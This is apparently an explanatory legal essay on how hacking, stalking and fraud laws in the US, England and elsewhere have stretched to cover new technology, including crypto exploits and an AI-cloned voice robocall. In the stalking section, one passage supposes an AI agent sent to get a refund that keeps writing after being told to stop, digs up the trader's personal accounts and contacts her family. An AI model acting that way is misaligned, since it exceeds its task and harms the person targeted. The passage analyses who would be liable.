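The plan also looks inflexible in a way that the CMA's original drafters tried to avoid. Accredited researchers would have to carry out tests themselves rather than direct others to do so. That rule does not fit firms where senior staff supervise juniors, and it fits even less well with AI agents that search for vulnerabilities on their own. The proposals, as briefed, did not address whether an agent's work would count as its user's. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders now need to run this kind of automated testing at scale, because attackers already use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws faster than human teams can deal with them.

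Parliament has since passed a different law with a similar name, which does not appear to include the hacking reform. The government introduced the National Security (State Threats) Bill on 9 June 2026. According to the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* factsheets, it became law on 8 July. Its official summary, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), describes a power to designate bodies linked to hostile foreign states, with new criminal sanctions, and does not mention the Computer Misuse Act. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, from July, says that the government still expected to bring the hacking reform forward in a "forthcoming" National Security Bill. Until Parliament passes that reform, a British researcher who knowingly tests a stranger's system without permission can commit the same offence as Cuthbert, even if the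 owner is later grateful.

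## How did stalking become a crime, and did the crime survive the move online?

Legislatures wrote hacking laws because a single act, such as logging in with a stranger's password, fitted no existing offence. Stalking was different because the harm could build up over many acts. A man who waits outside a former partner's office, telephones her every night and leaves flowers on her doorstep may do nothing on any one day that a court would punish, but after a few months she may be afraid to leave home.

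The older offences applied to one incident at a time. Assault traditionally requires the victim to fear immediate violence, so watching someone from across the street is not usually enough. Threat offences require a threat, and trespass requires the offender to enter somebody's property, which a stalker may never do. In the 1950s and 1960s, American legislatures made it a crime to pester people by telephone, and many states later extended these laws to other communications. According to *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking*, a law review article, these harassment laws did not help much because they rarely covered following or watching a person, treated each message as a separate offence, and carried penalties so light that a conviction could leave the victim worse off.

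### California's new offence

In July 1989 a fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after stalking her for three years. The same year, men in Orange County killed several women who had obtained restraining orders against them. Edward Royce, the state senator who sponsored California's stalking law, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that violations of such orders were hard to prove and usually led to only brief jail time. Police therefore could not act until a serious crime had occurred.

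California passed the country's first stalking law in 1990 and defined the crime by a pattern of conduct. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant repeatedly followed or harassed the victim, made a credible threat, and intended to put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. A legal counsel to a state Senate committee told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that one credible threat was enough if continual harassment accompanied it.

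Other states quickly copied the idea. Forty had done so by the time The Christian Science Monitor published *States Crack Down on `Stalking'*, and by 1993 every state and the District of Columbia had criminalised stalking.

Many of them also copied the credible threat requirement, which was a mistake. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* cites a National Institute of Justice survey in which fewer than half of victims had received a direct threat, though all reported great distress. Many stalkers are deluded or infatuated and want affection. When the institute drafted a model law in 1993, it advised states to leave the requirement out, and some dropped it or kept it only for a more serious version of the offence.

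California still requires a credible threat, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *California § 646.9* (2026), although fear for the victim's safety is now enough. Later amendments also allow a pattern of conduct to imply the threat. According to UCSB Police's *California Penal Code §646.9*, the stalker must intend to frighten the victim but need not intend to carry out the threat.

### England did both in one year

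Within a few months, English law stretched an old offence and created a new one. Over three months in 1994, Robert Ireland repeatedly telephoned three women, mostly at night, and stayed silent or breathed heavily. The women suffered psychiatric illness. He pleaded guilty to assault occasioning actual bodily harm under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison (House of Lords, 1997). Anthony Burstow harassed a woman who had ended their friendship, using silent calls, hate mail and unwanted visits, until she became severely depressed. He was charged with inflicting grievous bodily harm.

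Neither man had touched his victims, so the prosecution needed the courts to accept that a silent call could be an assault and that a mental illness could be "bodily" harm. On the first point, the Court of Appeal in *Regina v Ireland* had reasoned that a caller can frighten a victim just as easily as someone standing at the window. In an earlier case, a man had frightened a woman in that way by staring into her home at night.

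The Lords upheld both convictions on 24 July 1997. According to The Independent's law report, *Regina v Burstow; Regina v Ireland* (1997), they held that psychiatric illness could amount to bodily harm, that a person could inflict it without applying force to the body, and that silent telephone calls could be an assault. Lord Steyn reasoned that a woman who receives such a call may fear that the caller will be at her door within a minute or two.

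This stretch was easier to justify than the forgery charge in the Prestel case, because the 1861 Act exists to protect people from injury and these women were ill. But the charge still depended on facts that had little to do with stalking. The prosecution needed medical evidence of a recognised psychiatric illness, so terror or misery alone was not enough. For assault, it also had to show that the victim feared *immediate* violence, which is harder when the caller is plainly in another city.

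Parliament had already passed a more suitable law, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*. It received royal assent in March, and its main offences came into force in June, five weeks before the Lords ruled. The Act could not apply to calls made in 1994, but the Lords' ruling could, because court rulings on what the law means can apply to earlier conduct. The applicant in *S.W.* had complained about this retrospective effect.

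Section 1 prohibits a person from pursuing a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if they know, or ought to know, that it does. A defendant ought to know this if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. The Act does not define harassment, except to say that it includes causing alarm or distress. Conduct includes speech, and a course of conduct against one person requires conduct on at least two occasions. The victim can also sue for damages or an injunction. None of these provisions mentions a device, so the 1997 wording applied to text messages and social media without amendment.

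The Act's drawback is its breadth. Oxford University Press' *Protection from harassment or stalking* (2016), a textbook chapter, notes that Parliament passed the Act because of well-known stalking cases but worded it broadly enough to cover other activities. Companies have used it against protesters, for example. The main safeguard is a defence for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, which gives judges a lot of discretion.

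In 2012 Parliament added offences that use the word "stalking". The Home Office's *Impact Assessment* (2013) said the 1997 offences "were always intended to cover stalking behaviour", but campaigners argued that police were treating stalking as a minor nuisance. Section 2A applies to harassment that involves acts associated with stalking, and gives examples such as following someone, loitering, spying, and monitoring a person's email or internet use. 9 Park Place's *Stalking* (2012), a note by a barristers' chambers, pointed out that the new offence was harder to prove than ordinary harassment because prosecutors also had to prove these acts. It carried the same six-month maximum sentence as harassment, so its main value was the label and a new police power to search premises with a warrant.

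Section 4A filled a gap in the 1997 Act. The Act's serious offence required the victim to fear violence on at least two occasions, so it did not cover a persistent admirer who never seemed violent. Section 4A covers stalking that causes either that fear or serious alarm or distress with a substantial effect on the victim's daily life. The maximum sentence for both offences is now ten years.

### The American federal statute

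Congress had to amend its law more often because the original offence required the stalker to travel. The statute and its official notes, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and earlier versions quoted in later court rulings show how the offence expanded.

| Year | Conduct and intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Crossing a state line, or travelling within federal territory, with intent to injure or harass | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury |
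| 2000 | Also using the mail or any facility of interstate commerce, with intent to kill, injure or cause such fear | Unchanged |
| 2006 | Also using an "interactive computer service"; intent to harass or cause substantial emotional distress now enough | Substantial emotional distress now enough |
| 2013 | Also using electronic communication services; victim of online stalking need no longer be in another state | Attempted or reasonably expected distress now enough |
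| 2018 | Unchanged | Fear for a pet, service animal or horse now enough |
| 2020 | Unchanged | Unchanged, but higher maximum sentence if the victim is under 18 |

The references to computers may have added little. Before the 2006 amendment, prosecutors had used the statute against a man who sent sexual messages by email, telephone and post to a television reporter he had never met. A federal appeals court rejected his free-speech challenge in *United States v. Bowker* (2004). The internet is a facility of interstate commerce, so the 2000 wording probably covered online stalking.

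The change from fear to distress mattered much more. Fear of death is a narrow harm that hardly any legitimate speech is meant to cause. Substantial emotional distress describes more accurately what stalking does to people, but satire, investigative journalism and religious quarrels can cause it too.

### Distress and free speech

*United States v. Cassidy* tested the amended law. William Cassidy had joined a Buddhist centre in Maryland, claiming to be a reincarnated master. Its leader, identified as A.Z., promoted him to chief operating officer. He held the post for two weeks in 2008, then left after she confronted him about his claim. The government accused him of harassing her through blogs and Twitter. One account alone had allegedly posted about 8,000 tweets, and the centre believed nearly all of them were about A.Z. or the centre. For a year and a half, she reportedly left her house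 only to see a psychiatrist.

Judge Roger Titus of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dismissed the indictment in *United States of America v. William Lawrence Cassidy* (2011). He compared a blog to a bulletin board in a colonist's front yard, which a neighbour has to walk over to read, whereas a telephone call, letter or email goes directly to its target. He reasoned that A.Z. could have ignored the blog and blocked the tweets. She was also a public religious figure, and much of what Cassidy wrote attacked her qualifications as a teacher. Titus held that the statute was unconstitutional as applied to Cassidy, but did not strike it down.

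Segal and Stinson (2016), in *Indicting Invective in the Internet Age*, thought this narrow ruling did not protect speech enough, but it may have protected speech too much. Titus's appendix listed several tweets as threats, yet prosecutors had charged only under the part of the statute about distress, not the part about fear of death or injury. The bulletin board comparison also assumes that the victim is the only reader who matters. A victim who ignores a hostile blog still has to live with employers and neighbours who read it.

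Albany County, New York, made a much more basic drafting error in its 2010 cyberbullying law. The law covered "any act of communicating" by electronic or mechanical means if it had no legitimate purpose and was intended to "harass, annoy, threaten", taunt or humiliate another person, among other aims. A month after the law took effect, a 16-year-old posted photographs of classmates on Facebook with descriptions of their supposed sexual habits. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal on constitutional grounds.

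New York's highest court struck the law down in *People v Marquan M.* (2014). Judge Victoria Graffeo observed that legislators had set out to protect children but had made it a crime to telephone an adult to annoy them, or to disclose private information about a company by email. The county asked the court to save the law by limiting it to sexual material meant to hurt children. The majority refused because no one reading the text could tell that it was limited in that way.

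Judge Robert Smith, dissenting, would have struck a few defective words from the law and kept the rest. He pointed out that the same court had twice upheld laws that used the phrase "no legitimate purpose" or similar wording. But one of those laws was an anti-stalking statute that required a course of conduct, which is what separates stalking from an unpleasant remark. Albany's law required only one message. Legislatures have since created separate offences for intimate images, which cover part of what the boy did.

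The US Supreme Court addressed the mental element of the crime in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local musician he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal greetings, others suggested that he was watching her, and one read, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him under a Colorado law against repeatedly communicating with someone in a way that causes them serious emotional distress and would cause a reasonable person the same.

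The court vacated the judgment by seven votes to two. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated the case as one about threats. It held that the First Amendment requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence. Colorado had proved only that a reasonable person would have seen them that way. Kagan worried that people would hold back lawful speech for fear that it might be judged a threat.

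However, prosecutors had dropped the charge that required a credible threat before the case went to trial. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* argues that the justices therefore decided an "imaginary case". The paper blames a 2010 precedent, *United States v. Stevens*, which protects nearly all speech outside a few historical categories. Those categories include threats but not stalking, which no American legislature had criminalised before 1990, so lawyers have an incentive to describe stalking as something else.

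*How Stalking Became Free Speech*, another law review article, goes further and says the ruling "effectively established a First Amendment right to stalk". That seems too strong, because recklessness is not hard to prove against a man who keeps opening accounts after a woman blocks him. The stalkers most likely to benefit are the seriously deluded, who may honestly believe that their attention is welcome. English law treats them more harshly. In 2001 the Court of Appeal upheld the harassment conviction of a man with schizophrenia who had written menacing letters to his MP, because the "reasonable person" in the 1997 Act is not assumed to have the defendant's illness.

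The general objection to these laws is that they let a jury punish speech for upsetting someone. A reporter who keeps calling a reluctant official, or a protester who returns to the same office every week, also pursues a course of conduct knowing it is unwelcome. Defenders reply that stalking laws protect a right to be left alone, which American courts recognised long before *Stevens*. In 1970 the Supreme Court let householders refuse sexually provocative mail, even though the senders had a constitutional right to distribute it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her separate opinion in *Counterman* that repeated, unwanted, direct contact raises fewer free-speech concerns than a single remark, and she thought recklessness "amply sufficient" to convict someone of it.

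The reply is convincing for messages sent *to* a person, since the sender can still tell everybody else, but much less so for posts *about* a person, as in *Cassidy*. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* proposes that courts require some culpable mental state and exclude speech on important public matters. Some courts have set limits of their own. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the federal statute by reading intent to "harass" as intent to distress the victim through threats, intimidation or something similar.

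### Trackers, and how often prosecutors use these laws

Location trackers exposed another gap. Someone who hides a tracker in a car acts once, and the victim feels no fear until they find it, so an offence that requires repetition or fear may not apply yet. Several states responded with separate offences. In the late 1990s, California made it a crime to use an electronic tracking device to follow a person's movements without consent, and defined the device as one attached to a vehicle or other movable thing. That definition covers an Apple AirTag, which went on sale in 2021, but applies less clearly where a stalker uses an app on the victim's phone or a shared account. Florida's 2015 law covers tracking applications as well as devices, and the state made the offence a felony in 2024. The better drafting in both countries describes the act of surveillance. The English list of stalking behaviour,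 for example, includes "watching or spying on a person", though the prosecution still has to prove a course of conduct.

Technology is now part of most stalking. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that about 3.4 million people aged 16 or over experienced stalking in 2019. About four in five reported stalking through technology, a category that includes ordinary phone calls, and about two-thirds reported traditional methods such as following. Only 29 per cent said the police had been told.

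Prosecutions are rare by comparison. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, counted a little over 400 federal cyberstalking cases between 2010 and 2020, although states handle most stalking. Police in England and Wales recorded more than 100,000 stalking offences a year in the early 2020s, partly because new counting rules classed more harassment by former partners as stalking. Fewer than one in ten led to a charge, and campaigners put the share ending in conviction below 2 per cent. The wording of the English Act is unlikely to explain this, because it is among the broadest in either country. The offence requires a pattern, so police need records that let them connect incidents victims may report months apart and to different officers.

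### When software repeats the conduct

The case is easy when a person programs a computer to send an abusive message every hour, because the program carries out that person's plan. Suppose instead that someone asks an AI agent to get a refund from a small trader, and the agent keeps writing after she asks it to stop, finds her personal accounts and contacts her family. This is plausible, because AI agents acted against real people in 2026.

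The American federal statute would probably not apply to the user. It requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to place someone under surveillance for one of those purposes, and the user wanted a refund. The 2013 amendment loosened the harm requirement to cover conduct "reasonably expected" to cause distress, but it kept the intent requirement. The law does not treat the agent as a person who can commit the offence, whatever its purpose may have been.

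English law offers more grounds for holding the user liable. A user who sees the trader's complaints and leaves the agent running may well be someone who "ought to know" that harassment is taking place. Section 7(3A) of the Act also covers people who act through others. If one person procures another's conduct, it counts as the procurer's own, and the court judges the procurer's knowledge and purpose by what they contemplated or could reasonably have foreseen at the time. That would be a sensible test for a user who sets an agent a task, but the section covers only the conduct of "a person", and a criminal court would find it hard to read that as including software.

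A civil case, *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), dealt with alleged harassment by computer-generated letters. Lisa Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier, but the company kept sending her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer generated them. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim, noting that people had programmed the computer and entered the data. That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent that chose for itself whom to contact and what to write.

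Repetition is also weaker evidence of fault when a machine does the repeating. A person who sends fifty messages after being told to stop almost certainly knows the messages are unwelcome, which is one reason Sotomayor was less worried about stalking laws than about laws on single remarks. An agent may send fifty because nobody gave it a limit, so satisfying the two-occasion rule would show very little about its user. Courts would have to look for fault elsewhere, most obviously in what the user did after learning about the messages. A victim can inform the user by complaining, or by getting an injunction against the user, who then commits an offence by breaching it without reasonable excuse.

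## Why did fraud law need so little rewriting, and where did it break?

American legislatures had to create the crime of stalking in 1990, but federal prosecutors still charge fraud under a statute from 1872, when swindlers usually had to write to strangers in other states to cheat them. Prosecutors have used that mail fraud statute, or the 1952 wire fraud statute modelled on it, against people who sold worthless land by post, sold fake investments by telephone or used email to lure victims to fake bank login pages.

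The mail fraud statute requires both a wrong, the scheme to defraud, and a use of the mail. The use of the mail gives the federal government a reason to be involved, since ordinary cheating is a matter for the states. The version quoted in *Brand v. United States* (Circuit Court, N.D. New York, 1880) covered anyone who devised "any scheme or artifice to defraud", planned to carry it out by correspondence, and posted or collected a letter in doing so, but Congress did not define "defraud".

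The defendant in the US Supreme Court case *Durland v. United States* (1896) had sold bonds through the post that, according to the indictment, he never intended to honour. Under the older offence of false pretences, a cheat had to lie about an existing fact, and a promise about the future did not count, however insincere. Durland argued that the mail fraud statute had the same limit. Justice David Brewer replied that this reading would strip the statute of its value by excluding schemes that offered only "the allurement of a promise" (reproduced on the case-law site OpenJurist). In 1909 Congress added false promises to the text.

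The offence is also broad because the scheme need not succeed. The crime is using the mail to carry it out, so a prosecutor does not have to find a victim who believed the lie or lost money.

When technology changed, Congress mostly added new means of communication to the law and left the description of the wrong alone. The wire fraud statute of 1952 repeated the mail fraud wording for interstate wire, radio and television, and in 1994 Congress added private couriers to the mail statute. Email and web traffic travel by wire, so the 1952 text covered internet fraud without amendment. It had earlier covered Seidlitz's copying of source code over a telephone line.

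### A stopgap for new frauds

In early 1971 Thomas Maze took his flatmate's credit card and car, left Louisville, Kentucky, and stayed at motels in California, Florida and Louisiana. Each motel posted its sales slips to the Louisville bank that had issued the card. Prosecutors charged Maze with mail fraud over bills totalling $301.85, and a jury convicted him.

In *United States v. Maze* (1974), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the mail fraud statute did not apply. The mailing had to be "for the purpose of executing" the scheme, and Maze's scheme was complete when he checked out. Mailing the slips only made him more likely to be caught, and he would probably have preferred the motels to lose them. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the bank was the real victim and that the slow post had given Maze time to keep spending.

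Chief Justice Warren Burger defended the mail fraud law as a "stopgap device" for dealing with a new kind of fraud until Congress can pass a law aimed at it. Before the Securities Act of 1933, prosecutors brought most criminal cases over fraudulent share sales as mail fraud. They used the same charge against loan sharks until 1968, and against sellers of undeveloped land until Congress regulated that industry.

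Burger's examples make a good case for stretching a broad offence first and writing a specific one later, when legislators understand the problem. But "stopgap" seems the wrong word for the broad offence, since he pointed out that mail fraud counts still filled pages of securities indictments forty years after Congress passed a specific securities law. The majority replied that if the government wanted to fight schemes the statute did not cover, it had to do so "at the initiative of Congress and not of this Court".

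Congress had made credit card fraud a federal crime in 1970, but only for purchases of $5,000 or more, so that offence did not cover Maze's conduct either. He still had a five-year sentence for taking the car, under the motor vehicle statute that had not covered McBoyle's aeroplane. Later in 1974 Congress lowered the threshold to $1,000.

The mail fraud charge in *Maze* failed because the scheme was not closely enough tied to the mail, though the conduct fit the idea of fraud. A modern card terminal usually contacts the bank before the guest gets the room, so the wire fraud statute would easily cover the same conduct.

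### The price of breadth

Because Congress had not defined "defraud", prosecutors also used the statute against people who had not cheated anyone out of money. By the 1970s lower courts accepted that an official who took secret payments defrauded the public of honest government, even if the public paid no more than it otherwise would have.

*McNally v. United States* (1987) concerned Kentucky politicians who had steered the state's insurance business to an agency on condition that it shared its commissions with companies they chose, including one that two of them controlled. The US Supreme Court described the charge as defrauding citizens of "their right to have the Commonwealth's affairs conducted honestly". It held by seven votes to two that the statute protected only money and property, and said Congress must speak more clearly if it wanted the statute to cover more.

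Congress answered the next year with a single sentence defining a scheme to defraud to include one to deprive another of "the intangible right of honest services". This was hardly clearer, since an employee who phones in sick to watch a football match also deprives an employer of honest services. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), an appeal by the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, the court upheld the provision by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks, though three justices thought it was too vague to uphold.

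Prosecutors in New York had another theory, that a person commits fraud by depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision. They used it against Louis Ciminelli, a contractor who had helped tailor the bidding requirements for a state-funded development in Buffalo so that his company would win. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) the court unanimously rejected the theory because such information is not a traditional form of property. If the court had accepted it, almost any lie in business could have been a federal crime.

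In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), by contrast, the court upheld fraud convictions even though the victim got satisfactory work for its money. A painting contractor had won work from Pennsylvania's transport department by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed paperwork along. The court held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone's money commits fraud even without intending to leave them worse off.

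The two rulings can be reconciled, because the contractor in *Kousisis* sought the state's money, while the theory in *Ciminelli* rested on information alone. But most people who withhold information in a deal also want to be paid, so the same facts may fit either description. *Second Circuit Panels Diverge on Applying Supreme Court's Narrowing of Fraud Statutes* (Anello and Albert, 2025) describes two decisions from the same federal appeals court that took different approaches to the Supreme Court's limits.

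The mail and wire fraud statutes are therefore durable only in the sense that they have kept reaching new frauds for a century and a half. They have also repeatedly reached conduct that was not fraud in any ordinary sense, and it took decades of appeals, in cases where the defendants had already stood trial, to narrow their reach.

### Copying without profit

David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at MIT, ran a bulletin board on the university's network in 1993 and 1994. Users uploaded commercial software, including Excel and *SimCity 2000*, and others downloaded it for free. The government put the copyright owners' losses at more than $1 million. But criminal copyright law at the time covered only people who infringed for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and LaMacchia had made no money from the board.

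Prosecutors instead charged LaMacchia with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He had used wires and had arguably schemed to deprive software companies of licence fees, but Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the charge in *United States v. LaMacchia* (1994). Stearns relied on a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that bootleg Elvis Presley recordings were not "stolen" goods, because copyright is not ordinary property and Congress had chosen the criminal penalties for infringement with care. If copying over a wire were wire fraud, prosecutors could ignore those choices. Stearns also worried that the charge would make criminals of the many people who copied a single program at home.

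Stearns had no sympathy for LaMacchia. He thought criminal penalties probably should apply to large-scale copying without a profit motive, but Congress would have to create them. Congress did so almost three years later with the No Electronic Theft Act of December 1997. The Act made it a crime to copy or distribute, within 180 days, works with a total retail value of more than $1,000, whether or not the offender made money. It also defined financial gain to include receiving other copyrighted works, which covered people who swapped files.

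This narrow amendment to the right statute covered the file-sharing services that appeared soon afterwards. It was less useful against streaming, because the felony provisions applied to copying and distributing works, not performing them in public. Congress made large-scale commercial streaming a felony in 2020.

English law had a broader offence, conspiracy to defraud. In *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1975), the defendant had paid cinema employees to lend him films so that he could make and sell pirate copies. The House of Lords upheld his conviction, holding that the offence did not require deception, only an agreement to injure someone's property rights by dishonest means. But a conspiracy needs at least two people. In 2002 the Law Commission recommended abolishing the offence because it was so vague, but Parliament kept it.

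### Lying to a machine

Apart from conspiracy, English fraud law used to consist of several offences of obtaining something by deception, each specifying what the offender had to obtain. Deceiving someone means making them believe something false, and a machine such as a ticket barrier has no beliefs. In *Davies v Flackett* (1972), a motorist had left an automatic car park without paying. The Divisional Court upheld the acquittal and doubted that anyone could commit a deception offence without a human mind to deceive. Parliament treated machines like people in the Forgery Act of 1981, the statute in the Prestel case, but did not do the same for deception.

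*R v Preddy* (1996) exposed a different weakness. The defendants had lied on mortgage applications, and the human beings who read them had believed the lies. The lenders paid electronically, and prosecutors charged the defendants with obtaining property "belonging to another". The House of Lords reasoned as follows:

1. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer.
2. When a lender transfers money, the debt that its bank owes it shrinks, and a new debt, owed by the borrower's bank to the borrower, comes into existence.
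3. The new debt never belonged to the lender, so the borrower has not obtained anything that belonged to another.

The Lords quashed the convictions. The borrowers would have been guilty if the lenders had handed over banknotes, although the lie and the loss would have been the same. Within about five months, Parliament created an offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception. The new offence covered future transfers but not earlier ones, and other people convicted on the same basis appealed.

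The Fraud Act 2006 replaced the deception offences with a single offence of fraud. A person commits it by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause somebody a loss or a risk of loss. Nobody has to believe the representation or hand anything over, so *Davies* and *Preddy* lose most of their importance. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications, "with or without human intervention", for example by typing a stranger's card number into a website.

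The new offence drew the same objection as mail fraud, that it was too broad. The criminal law scholar David Ormerod titled an early article on the Act *Criminalising Lying?*, because a dishonest boast in a sales pitch can fall within the Act's wording even if the customer doesn't believe it. Almost the only thing separating crime from exaggeration is the requirement of dishonesty, which juries judge by ordinary standards. Parliament accepted this breadth so that the offence would not need amending for each new method of payment. Section 2(5) covers people who lie to machines, but leaves open the case of an AI agent that lies without being told to.

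Germany had added a computer fraud offence, section 263a, twenty years earlier, in 1986, because its general fraud offence requires a human being to fall into error. Section 263a applies to a person who seeks an unlawful gain and damages another's assets by influencing the result of a data processing operation. The offender can do so by using false data, tampering with the program, using data without authorisation, or otherwise influencing the process without authorisation.

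The last two methods involve no lie, which makes the section useful but leaves courts to decide what "unauthorised" means. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the section to a man who had used illegally obtained knowledge of a gambling machine's program to press its buttons at the winning moments, although he had entered nothing false. In 2001 the court declined to apply it to a customer who used their own bank card to withdraw more than their agreement with the bank allowed, because it treated use as unauthorised only if the same conduct would have deceived a human clerk. This test stops the section from making every breach of contract a crime, a safeguard the American and British hacking statutes lacked. Even so, the section did not help in the Braunschweig crypto case.

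Australian courts used the existing law of larceny to convict a man who misused a cash machine. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the man had closed his bank account but kept the card. He used it to withdraw $200 from a machine in Adelaide while the machine was offline and could not check his balance. The bank had programmed the machine to pay any cardholder who entered the right code while it was offline, so the defence argued that the bank had consented to the withdrawal. The High Court upheld the conviction, holding that the bank had not consented to pay a man with no account just because it had programmed the machine in a way that made fraud easier.

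A machine has no mind, so it can neither be deceived nor give consent. The court could therefore ignore the machine and ask what the people who ran the bank would have accepted. This works well when the machine hands over cash, because a larceny charge accurately describes both the conduct and the loss. It works less well when the machine provides a service or alters a bank balance, because there is no object to take.

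### When the code has no rules

Prosecutors in New York have recently tried to apply wire fraud law to software that runs without a company employee supervising each transaction. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform whose code automatically lent money to users who had enough collateral. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's own token, used his inflated position as collateral, and borrowed about $110 million of other users' assets. Prosecutors said he had no intention of repaying the loans.

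A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the commodities fraud and market manipulation convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud because he had not said anything false. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge noted that the platform had no rules about borrowing, no ban on manipulation and no formal requirement to repay. The "borrow" button could just as well have had another label. The platform had calculated the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

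The government has appealed. In its December 2025 brief, summarised in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, it argues that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the platform's user guide described interest and minimum collateral. It also compares the code to the software that banks use to approve loans, and points out that humans controlled the code and could pause it.

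That comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who types a false income into a bank's website has lied, whoever or whatever reads it. Eisenberg entered no false figure, and the software read the actual market price, although he had distorted it. His conduct is better described as market manipulation, which is a separate offence, but the judge set aside that conviction on geographic grounds. The argument about the word "borrow" is stronger because it rests on a promise, and insincere promises have counted as fraud since *Durland*.

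The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023. Their victims were traders whose bots watch for pending purchases on the Ethereum network, buy just ahead of them, and sell just after. Computers called validators add transactions to Ethereum in blocks. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which withholds the contents of a proposed block until the validator has committed to it. The brothers ran their own validators and posted purchases as bait for the bots. When it was their turn to add a block, they sent the relay, the intermediary holding the block, a signed message with some false data. A bug made the relay release the contents anyway. The brothers then rearranged the transactions so that the bots bought the bait tokens but could not resell them.

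The jury deadlocked in November 2025. Prosecutors wanted a retrial, while the defence compared the case to Eisenberg's, as DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing* reports. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men. She said the question was whether the evidence could support the charges, not whether their conduct was "right or moral", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

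Fraud requires a *material* misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood capable of influencing the decision it is aimed at. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false data the brothers put in the message had no effect on how the relay behaved. A human clerk might have acted on any false entry in a form, but with software a court can establish exactly which entries mattered. If a bug makes the program ignore the false ones, the attempted deception can become immaterial.

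Clarke also relied on the setting, describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). The prosecution had argued that validators implicitly promise to act honestly. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had worried that this theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on them. The worry is reasonable, since a defendant should be able to find the rule before breaking it. But the absence of terms helped to take a $25 million scheme outside fraud law, the reverse of the problem in *Drew*, where a website's terms nearly turned a lie about age into a crime.

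The government cannot appeal Clarke's ruling, because double jeopardy protects an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury. It can appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had found him guilty, and a higher court could restore that verdict. Eisenberg's case is therefore the better opportunity for a higher court to decide how fraud law applies to these platforms.

Prosecutors have had more success with hacking law. In October 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict Jonathan Spalletta, a Maryland cybersecurity consultant, of computer fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from the crypto exchange Uranium Finance (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*; McClallen, 2026, *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*). The defence had argued that he did not actually damage the exchange (Law360, *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage'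 Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*). A computer damage charge depends on damage and authorisation rather than a false statement, so it avoids the difficulty that defeated the other two prosecutions. But authorisation may be just as hard to judge when a platform is open to everyone.

### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. Kramer had deceived people by wire, but this was not wire fraud, because he was not trying to get the voters' money or property.

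The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, acted within three weeks. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February the FCC ruled that "artificial" includes AI-generated voices. This stretched the word only modestly, and Kramer's message was prerecorded in any case. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because a company might otherwise claim that nothing was recorded and that the voice was not "artificial" as Congress meant the word.

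In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a 2009 statute that forbids falsifying caller identification with intent to defraud or cause harm. His calls had displayed the telephone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Because the fine did not depend on the new reading of the 1991 Act, the FCC avoided the objection that it was punishing Kramer under a ruling it had made after the calls. Kramer said he would not pay.

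New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, under offences that did not mention AI. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because he had not put his name on the ballot. It also argued that the message never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Juries do not give reasons, but a human impressionist could have made most of these arguments, so the acquittal is weak evidence that cloned voices need their own offence.

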